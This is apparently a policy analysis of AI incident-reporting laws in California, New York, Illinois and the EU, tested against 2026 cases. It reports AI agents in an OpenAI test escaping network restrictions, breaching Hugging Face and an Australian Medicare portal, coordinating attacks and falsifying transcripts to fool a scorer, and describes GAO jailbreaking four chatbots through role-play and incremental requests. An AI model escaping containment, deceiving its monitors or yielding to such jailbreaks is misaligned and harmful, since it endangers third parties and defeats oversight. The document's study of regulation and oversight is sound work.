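The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat them almost word for word:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them, that results in death or bodily injury;
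- harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Damage to intangible property counts, but a fall in a company's share value does not.

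Only the deception category exempts testing, and only when the evaluation is "designed to elicit this behavior". The laws also clearly apply to unreleased models, because they cover any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and require a report to specify whether the incident involved internal use. The state laws therefore avoid the two main problems with the AI Kill Switch Act's definitions. Their own problem is the level of harm they require. In the three categories other than deception, an incident has to involve physical injury or a catastrophe.

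The three laws differ more in their procedures.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that one has occurred, or having enough facts for a reasonable belief | Having enough facts for a reasonable belief |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
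| First annual summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
| Maximum penalty for failing to report | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Individual reports are exempt from all three states' public records laws. The annual summaries go to the governor and the legislature and can describe incidents only in anonymised, aggregated form.

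Under the law, every developer of a frontier model has to report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to report.

The laws also partly address the industry's complaint about duplicate reports. Each lets a developer comply by following a federal reporting rule once state officials have recognised that rule as at least roughly equivalent. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would recognise a federal rule only if it also required independent audits. Congress has not yet passed such a rule.

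### Applying the definition

The table applies the state definition to the Hugging Face breach and to GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. SB 53 was not yet in force during the campaign, so the second column is hypothetical even for California.

| Element | Hugging Face breach | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model, by training compute | Probably | Probably |
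| Access to model weights that causes death or injury | No | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No: no deaths, and known costs far below $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No: nobody was hurt | No |
| Model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Depends on interpretation | No: people deceived the model |
| Deception outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Probably, since the test measured hacking | Not relevant |
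| Deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Depends on interpretation | Not relevant |

OpenAI would have had to report the breach only if it met every part of the deception category. The agents had falsified some transcript entries, and many hoped to fool the test's automated scorer. The scorer belonged to OpenAI's test, so a regulator could argue that deceiving it meant subverting the developer's monitoring. OpenAI could reply that a scorer marks answers and is not a safety control. It could also point out that the METR investigators found few signs of agents hiding anything from OpenAI's staff. The agents did defeat a safety control when they exploited software flaws to get past the network restrictions, but that is not obviously deception.

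The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is even harder to apply. The agents attacked a company without human oversight, which the laws list as dangerous conduct, but the deception must also demonstrate a greater risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in losses. The laws do not specify what to compare the risk with or how large an increase is material. One developer could reasonably conclude that its agents' willingness to attack outsiders met this requirement, while another could conclude that the agents were only making an elaborate attempt to cheat on an exam.

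GTG-1002 falls much more clearly outside the law, which covers models that deceive their developers. In this case, the operators deceived Claude, and Claude's invented findings misled the operators rather than Anthropic. People also directed the campaign, so even if the damage had passed $1 billion, Anthropic could have argued that the attack had meaningful human oversight. The intrusions into Mexican government agencies would fall outside the law for similar reasons.

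The reporting duty in California's SB 53 leaves out most of the misuse that developers and security firms have disclosed since 2025. The law's findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" and loss of control among the possible sources of catastrophic risk, but legislators wrote the reporting duty for extreme versions of both.

The later test breaches do not fit the definition well either. Anthropic found that its models had not tried to hide what they were doing, so the deception category would not apply, and nobody has reported physical injuries in any of the cases. The same is true of the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal.

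### What California officials said

Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the homeland security division at California's emergency office, told a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that neither the breach nor the cases at Anthropic and Meta triggered the law.

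In a commentary on the three state laws, the Institute for Law & AI says it is "far from clear" whether they would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

Snow's view was well supported if he meant the categories that require injury or catastrophe. On deception, he lacked the best public evidence because he spoke 16 days before OpenAI's technical report and the METR investigation came out. The METR investigation revealed the falsified transcripts. With that evidence, officials could reach a different view of the same breach, though they would still have to decide what counts as materially increased risk.

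His statement leaves open whether OpenAI filed a report anyway, since a cautious developer could send one without conceding that the law required it. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of Cal OES, the state's emergency office, lets developers file incident reports confidentially, so an outsider would have no straightforward way to find out. The first annual summary might not help much, because it will be anonymised.

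Developers also have to send the emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. OpenAI's agents were running internally, so an assessment might have covered their attempts in May to get around network limits, even if none of them was a critical safety incident. But developers only have to summarise the assessments they make. If OpenAI's leaders did not know in early July that agents had a message board, an assessment based on what they knew would have left it out.

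SB 53 could also apply to the breach if OpenAI broke a commitment in its own safety framework. The law requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the framework must cover the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use. The attorney general could seek a penalty for a broken commitment without proving that a reportable incident had occurred. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had already accused OpenAI in February of violating the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

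### The wider definition that New York repealed

New York nearly had a law that fitted the breach much better. The first version of the RAISE Act required a report of any event suggesting that a model had caused or could cause "critical harm". Mondaq lists a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user" as one example, and the National Law Review lists a critical failure of technical or administrative controls as another.

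OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, and OpenAI's containment failed. OpenAI could still have argued that the breach did not suggest a danger of critical harm, which had a high threshold. But that argument would have been about what the model could do, and the state would not have needed to find an injury or prove deception.

Hochul had wanted a law closer to California's, with a 15-day deadline and a duty to report only once an incident had definitely happened. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes how legislative leaders won back the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief standard. The amendment she signed in March then replaced the old definition with California's, so the 72-hour deadline applies to a much smaller set of events. The reasonable-belief standard prevents a company from waiting until it is certain of the facts,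 but it does not expand the list of incidents.

### The European rules

The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold of harm. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable class, have to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
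- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

There is no minimum number of victims and no damage figure. The duty has applied since August 2025.

A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for an initial report, ranging from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. The Act does not require the AI Office to publish the reports it receives.

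Whether the Act would have covered the Hugging Face breach depends on which model was involved and whether stolen source code, credentials and test data amount to serious harm to property. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, so its smaller part in the breach is harder to exempt. If the theft does amount to serious harm to property, and the five days for reporting ran from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face, a report would have been due on 25 July.

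GTG-1002 fits the European rules better than the American ones. Claude was on the market, no testing exemption applied, and an incident can qualify even when the model leads to the harm only indirectly, which could include misuse by customers. Anthropic has not said how much damage the intrusions did or whether any victim was in the EU, so outsiders cannot tell whether the harm was serious enough to qualify.

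### How OpenAI and state officials responded

On 22 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that developers monitor models "under training or evaluation" for serious incidents. OpenAI defined such incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protections against models bypassing a developer's internal controls.

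That definition fits the Hugging Face breach well because it requires no injury and covers unreleased models. But the quoted proposal would only require developers to monitor, so an amendment would also have to require them to report what they found. Limiting these duties to training and evaluation could also leave gaps. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was researching public spending for OpenAI, and a company might classify that kind of task as ordinary internal use.

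OpenAI's own conduct was a better argument for a duty to report. Its security team documented the Medicare intrusion ten days before the company published its proposal, but OpenAI took almost three more weeks to tell the Australian government. The staff who wrote the proposal may not have known about the intrusion.

Several outlets presented the request as a reversal. Engadget says OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2024, but that bill dates from 2025. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* notes that in its August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI warned about the cost of fragmented regulation without naming SB 53. The article more fairly describes the new position as a change of emphasis.

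On 4 September the three state laws' main authors (Wiener, New York assemblymember Alex Bores and Illinois representative Daniel Didech) jointly called on AI companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework together, which third parties would verify. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them calling the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all". They said that the pact would not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

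They had good reason to worry about speed, since two of their three laws were not yet in force and the third had not required a report of the event that alarmed them. But the breach is stronger evidence for an agreement on containment than for one to slow development. Developers who had agreed to build models more slowly might still have run the same tests on the same network. A mandatory pause after an escape would have addressed the failure directly. The proposal for outside verification is more useful, if the verifiers can see internal tests as well as finished models.

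On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach under older kinds of law. He called the breach "entirely foreseeable" given the company's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims that OpenAI misled the public, engaged in unfair business practices and created a public nuisance. None of these claims depends on whether the breach was a critical safety incident.

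The lawsuit is consistent with Snow's statement, because conduct can be unlawful without being reportable, and SB 53 leaves a developer's duties under other laws in place. The claims are unproven, and OpenAI could argue that it disclosed the breach voluntarily and that its agents were seeking test material, not targeting members of the public. But litigation could produce evidence that an incident report would not, since each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. If the case reaches that stage, Bonta could ask why OpenAI restarted the tests.

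### What a filed report would add

The state laws require a report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. OpenAI's technical report, which no state law required, described months of earlier warnings and the role of each model. If the company had filed only the legal minimum, the state would have learned far less than the public did.

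A legal duty to report would not have produced a report on the Hugging Face breach much sooner either. OpenAI disclosed its link to the attack the day after discovering it, well within all the deadlines. Such a duty would have made more difference in cases that companies kept to themselves, such as Google's three intrusions. With a suitable definition, it would have required Google to report them or face a penalty.

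Reports to a single office would also be easier to compare than blog posts. An official who received accounts from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google within a few weeks could have noticed that Irregular had run all the tests, and could have asked whether other customers were affected. Journalists noticed the link only after the companies had published their accounts one at a time. The anonymised summaries would come too late to help an official do this, and might omit the contractor's name.

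Reporting under the three laws might not help the victims at all. The laws' reporting sections do not require a developer to notify an organisation attacked by the developer's model, unless an imminent danger to life makes that organisation an appropriate authority. California's emergency office can pass a report to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but the law does not mention private companies or foreign governments as recipients. Services Australia needed to know about the flaw in its server, but it would not have learned of it from a confidential report to the California office.

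Members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face could have filed one on 16 July. But it did not know at the time which model had attacked it, and officials do not have to review reports from anyone but developers.

A duty to report gives officials a developer's account but no independent way to check it. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review each report but gives the office no new power to inspect logs, question staff or order a company to preserve records. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those made reasonably and in good faith. That exception would protect a company that unknowingly relied on transcripts its AI agents had altered, and the state would still have inaccurate information. The law's whistleblower protections might help if staff knew that a report was false, but they cover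 only employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents.

Illinois comes closest to providing a check. From January 2028, large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year, give it access to the materials it needs and publish a redacted copy of its report. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither can have a financial interest in the other and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The audit covers the law's section on safety frameworks, but the duty to report incidents is in a separate section. An auditor could examine how a developer identifies incidents, because the framework must describe that, but the law does not explicitly require the auditor to check the developer's incident reports against its logs.

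## Arguments for and against making law from incident reports

The state definitions of a reportable incident leave out most of the cases disclosed since 2025, so legislators could use those cases to write better definitions. The main objection is that a few incidents, mostly described by the companies involved, are too little evidence for a law.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

The argument about how much evidence AI laws need is older than any of these cases. When Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that lawmakers should keep to existing rules until they understood AI's "marginal risk", meaning the danger it adds beyond that of other computer systems. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, and 16 co-authors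 took the more moderate position that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal policy".

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence can stop governments from getting the information they are waiting for. Developers hold much of it and often have no duty to release it. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also spent decades calling for more research to delay regulation. On this view, a legislature that waits chooses to accept whatever harm happens in the meantime.

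Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. They accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing a substantive rule, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because many of these produce information. Their list of 15 such measures includes incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent risk assessments.

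The history of tobacco shows that an industry can abuse demands for evidence, but not that everyone who makes such demands does. Casper and colleagues also point out that Bommasani's article did not disclose the commercial affiliations of five of its 17 authors. Readers should have been told, but the article could still be right about the standard of evidence.

The two sides were closer by July 2025. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), an interview about a later article by a larger group, Bommasani acknowledged that people had used the desire for evidence "to stymie governance". He wanted policy to help produce evidence faster through company transparency, outside testing before release and legal protection for good-faith researchers. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much evidence a costly measure needs.

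The evidence a law needs should probably depend more on the harm it would do if it were mistaken than on whether it regulates process or substance. If AI-assisted intrusions turned out to be a minor problem, a duty to report them would have taken some staff time at large developers, and Congress could repeal it. A permanent ban on superintelligence would do far more harm if its supporters were mistaken. A mandatory pause in testing after every sandbox escape would count as a process rule, but it could hold up a company's work for weeks, so it needs better evidence than a reporting duty does.

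Casado's objection applies to the misuse cases but has little force against the test breaches, which could not have happened without the agents.

### What a single incident can show

Tests measure only what their designers thought to look for. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, but only a real breach showed that about 1,200 agents would use a package store as a message board to organise an attack. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Those successes had led engineers to neglect safety warnings. A single failure is enough to disprove a claim that a safeguard is reliable, even if such failures are rare.

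Drafters can also use a single incident to test a draft law, for example by checking whether a proposed definition covers the facts of the Hugging Face breach. This is one of the best uses of incident reports because drafters don't need to know how common such breaches are. They only need an accurate account of what happened and a reason to want similar events covered.

However, accurate accounts take time. J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen argued on 30 July, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026), that the breach was a foreseeable failure of governance and that Congress should hold hearings immediately. Branch especially wanted to know what had happened between Hugging Face's defence of its systems and OpenAI's discovery of the activity. This was a good question, and OpenAI's technical report four weeks later showed how much the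 public still had to learn.

His proposed remedies do not follow as clearly from the breach. The first was to require developers to evaluate models capable of autonomous cyber operations before deploying them. OpenAI's agents broke out during an evaluation, so requiring more tests of this kind without also requiring better containment could cause more breaches. Early reports of an incident can be enough to justify an investigation, but lawmakers need to know much more before they can justify a particular rule.

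### Focusing events and policy windows

Supporters of quick action also argue that political attention will not last. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents put problems on the political agenda. He called these focusing events, meaning sudden, fairly rare events that are harmful or a sign of greater harm to come, and that policymakers and the public learn of at about the same time. They tend to have more effect when an organised group is ready to use them to argue for change.

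The Hugging Face breach fits this description well. GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage campaign, fits less well because Anthropic named no victims and the public saw no damage. Both also differ from a hurricane, which everyone can see, because an AI company may be able to decide whether and when the public learns of an intrusion. This matters for lawmaking, since Google's three test breaches could not focus anyone's attention while the company kept them secret.

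John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why timing matters. Kingdon described problems, proposed solutions and political conditions as three streams that develop largely separately. A policy window opens when they come together, usually briefly. People who already have a proposal try to attach it to the problem that is getting attention.

Some bills, like the AI Kill Switch Act, are older than their leading example, but critics can overstate the importance of this. It is to be expected under Kingdon's account, and a proposal can benefit from being drafted before a crisis. The better criticism is that the sponsors did not make the bill fit the event they cited.

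Haste carries another risk in Kingdon's account, since a policy window can close because lawmakers believe they have dealt with the problem. A weak law might therefore leave too little attention for a better one. Attention to AI has lasted longer than the theory might suggest, partly because new incidents kept appearing. Lori Trahan was still rewriting the FRONTIER Act in November, four months after the breach, and the Democrats' election victories have given supporters of regulation another opportunity in January.

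### How more reporting can look like more intrusions

The number of published cases depends on how many intrusions occur, how many of them are detected and how many of those are disclosed. The table uses invented figures to show how misleading the published number can be.

| | AI-assisted intrusions | Share detected | Share of detected cases disclosed | Published cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 20 |
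| Second year, same number of intrusions | 1,000 | 20% | 50% | 100 |
| Second year, half as many intrusions | 500 | 20% | 50% | 50 |
| Second year, twice as many intrusions but harder to detect | 2,000 | 5% | 20% | 20 |

In the second row, published cases rise fivefold only because detection and disclosure change. In the third row, they more than double while the real number of intrusions falls by half. The last row has the opposite error, with published cases holding steady while intrusions double.

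Something similar happened in 2026, when four developers acknowledged test breaches within about seven weeks. Some of the intrusions dated from months earlier, and Anthropic looked for its cases only after OpenAI's admission. The cluster of disclosures is good evidence that companies had missed or kept quiet about earlier breaches, but it does little to show that breaches became more frequent that summer.

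The *International AI Safety Report* gave the same warning about better detection. Even a real rise in attacks would be hard to attribute to AI, because investigators usually see what an attacker did but not whether AI helped.

Legislators can reduce this problem by asking companies how many tests or accounts they searched as well as how many incidents they found. Anthropic gave both numbers for its July review. If a law required companies to report these totals every year in the same form, the totals could eventually show a trend.

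### Whether a developer's interest discredits its report

Yann LeCun accused Anthropic in 2025 of exploiting fears of cyberattacks to win rules that would burden its rivals. Such a motive would be a reason to check a developer's report, but it would not make the report false. Victims' logs, indicators of compromise or a second investigator can help establish whether the intrusions happened.

A developer's motives can help readers decide what to check in its incident reports. When outsiders misuse its model, the developer has reason to exaggerate, because it benefits if the attackers seem formidable and its own detection seems essential. When its own agents break into another company, it has more reason to leave things out. The record broadly fits this pattern. Anthropic had to correct an exaggerated claim about GTG-1002's speed, and later accounts of the test breaches reported missed warnings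 and deleted records that earlier accounts had not mentioned.

Who would gain from the proposed rule is also relevant. The size thresholds in the two main House bills would spare large developers' smaller rivals most of the burden, but a ban on open-weight models would seriously harm some of them. Large developers may still favour rules that they can influence more easily than a growing competitor could.

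Evidence from another part of government somewhat supports a less cynical view. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests for public input about AI, looking for "information capture", in which companies gain control of a decision by supplying most of the technical information. Businesses cited less evidence overall than other commenters did in comments of equal length. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. All groups cited their own work, though a small cluster of organisations accounted for over half of these self-citations.

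Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone give industry control. They also cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that a rule can match a group's preferences even if the group has not captured the regulator. But the study counted citations, and one source can matter more than a hundred others. The House letter to Anthropic, for example, relied almost entirely on Anthropic's own report. Members of Congress also get information through private briefings, which a study of public comments cannot cover.

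Advocates of regulation have interests as well. Freedman and Hadfield, who support the FRONTIER Act, wrote that if OpenAI or Anthropic had kept silent, no independent institution would have discovered the incidents. That is largely true of Anthropic's test breaches, but Hugging Face detected and announced its own breach before OpenAI knew about it. Their case for outside verification remains reasonable, but legislators should check their account as they would a developer's.

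### Whether punishment discourages disclosure

A company that discloses an incident gives investigators and opposing lawyers material to use against it. OpenAI's disclosures led to letters from Congress, a Senate inquiry and a lawsuit by California. Other developers could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to disclose incidents.

The 2026 cases do not show whether criticism and legal action discourage companies from disclosing incidents. Anthropic published its first three test breaches nine days after OpenAI's admission, when criticism of OpenAI was already intense. In the same political climate, Google said nothing about its own until a newspaper asked. California sued OpenAI only in November, so it is too early to see how other companies will respond. Any incident that a company successfully hides will also be missing from the evidence.

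Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost a company $10 million in penalties and lost business, and that hiding it would cost $50 million if someone found out. A company that cared only about money would disclose if it thought the chance of discovery was above 20 percent. If the law halved the cost of prompt disclosure, the threshold would fall to 10 percent. Legislators can therefore encourage disclosure by treating prompt reports more leniently, punishing concealment more heavily or making discovery more likely, for example through duties to notify victims and protections for whistleblowers.

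Leniency need not cover the conduct that caused the incident. A regulator could waive the penalty for a minor breach that a company reports on time and still penalise the company for restarting a test it knew to be unsafe. If prompt reporting excused everything, a careless developer could treat disclosure as an easier alternative to containment.

The calculation also assumes that the company knows about the incident. A company that fears the consequences might avoid looking for incidents. Casper and colleagues quote common legal advice that warns companies about putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. They conclude that governments should require such documentation, so that keeping good records doesn't put a careful company at a disadvantage. For AI agents, this requirement would have to include a duty to monitor them.

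### The Government Accountability Office's test of four chatbots

Legislators can commission their own tests instead of waiting for companies to disclose incidents. On 18 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates and audits for Congress, published the results of a covert test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked the GAO to find out how people could misuse commercial AI.

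The test concerned physical attacks, not computer intrusions. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. Every chatbot refused at first, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). The investigators then tried role-playing, disguised requests and series of small, harmless-looking steps, and got usable information from each chatbot in under 12 hours. They combined this information with outside sources and their own experience, consulted experts and visited sites. GAO judged the plans largely viable, although they contained errors such as misplaced roads.

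This evidence avoids some of the problems with disclosures. A public body chose the chatbots and the method, and the developers did not know about the test, so no company could decide whether the public would hear of a failure. The small number of trials matters less because GAO was testing whether a determined person could get past the safeguards, and it succeeded with all four of the products it had identified as the most widely used.

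The results are much weaker evidence of how much AI helps an attacker. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that GAO acknowledged the details "were not novel" but said that plans which could have taken weeks or months took hours with AI. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports Anthropic's objection that GAO had no comparison group working without a chatbot. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that GAO agreed a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work. GAO's claim about weeks or months is therefore an estimate, much like Anthropic's claim that Claude let one operator do the work of ten. GAO could have tested its claim by giving a second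 team the same task with only a search engine.

The companies' replies also need checking. OpenAI said that when it replayed the requests behind 325 responses, its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, generally refused more often or gave safer answers. GAO did not verify this. Representatives of one company told GAO that about a third of its more than 300 prompts had received refusals and another third safer alternatives. These results offer limited reassurance because someone planning an attack can rephrase a request and needs only the answers that get through.

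| Evidence | Who selects the cases | Number of attempts known? | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident disclosures | Usually the company or the victim | Rarely | Finding failures that nobody had thought to test for |
| AISI's cyber tests | The tester | Yes, 122 runs | Estimating how often agents break rules under set conditions |
| GAO's covert test | Investigators, at a senator's request | Yes, one test of each chatbot | Checking whether consumer safeguards can fail |
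| *International AI Safety Report* | Its authors, from published research | Depends on the study | Weighing conflicting findings |

Hassan said the test showed that the threat was "no longer theoretical", a phrase Ted Lieu's office had also used about the Hugging Face breach. She will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress and has promised an early hearing. In a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), she said the committee would prioritize legislation. FedScoop reports that she is also considering requiring more rigorous safety testing.

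The GAO test supports that idea better than GTG-1002 did, because GAO found the weakness by testing. The test did not examine shutdown powers or the containment of agents, so it offers no support for legislating on either. Its findings will also date quickly, since the investigators used consumer models from the spring. If GAO repeated the test every year with the same method, Congress could learn whether safeguards were improving, and adding a team without AI would show how much the chatbots helped. Congress would not have to depend on what companies chose to disclose for this information.
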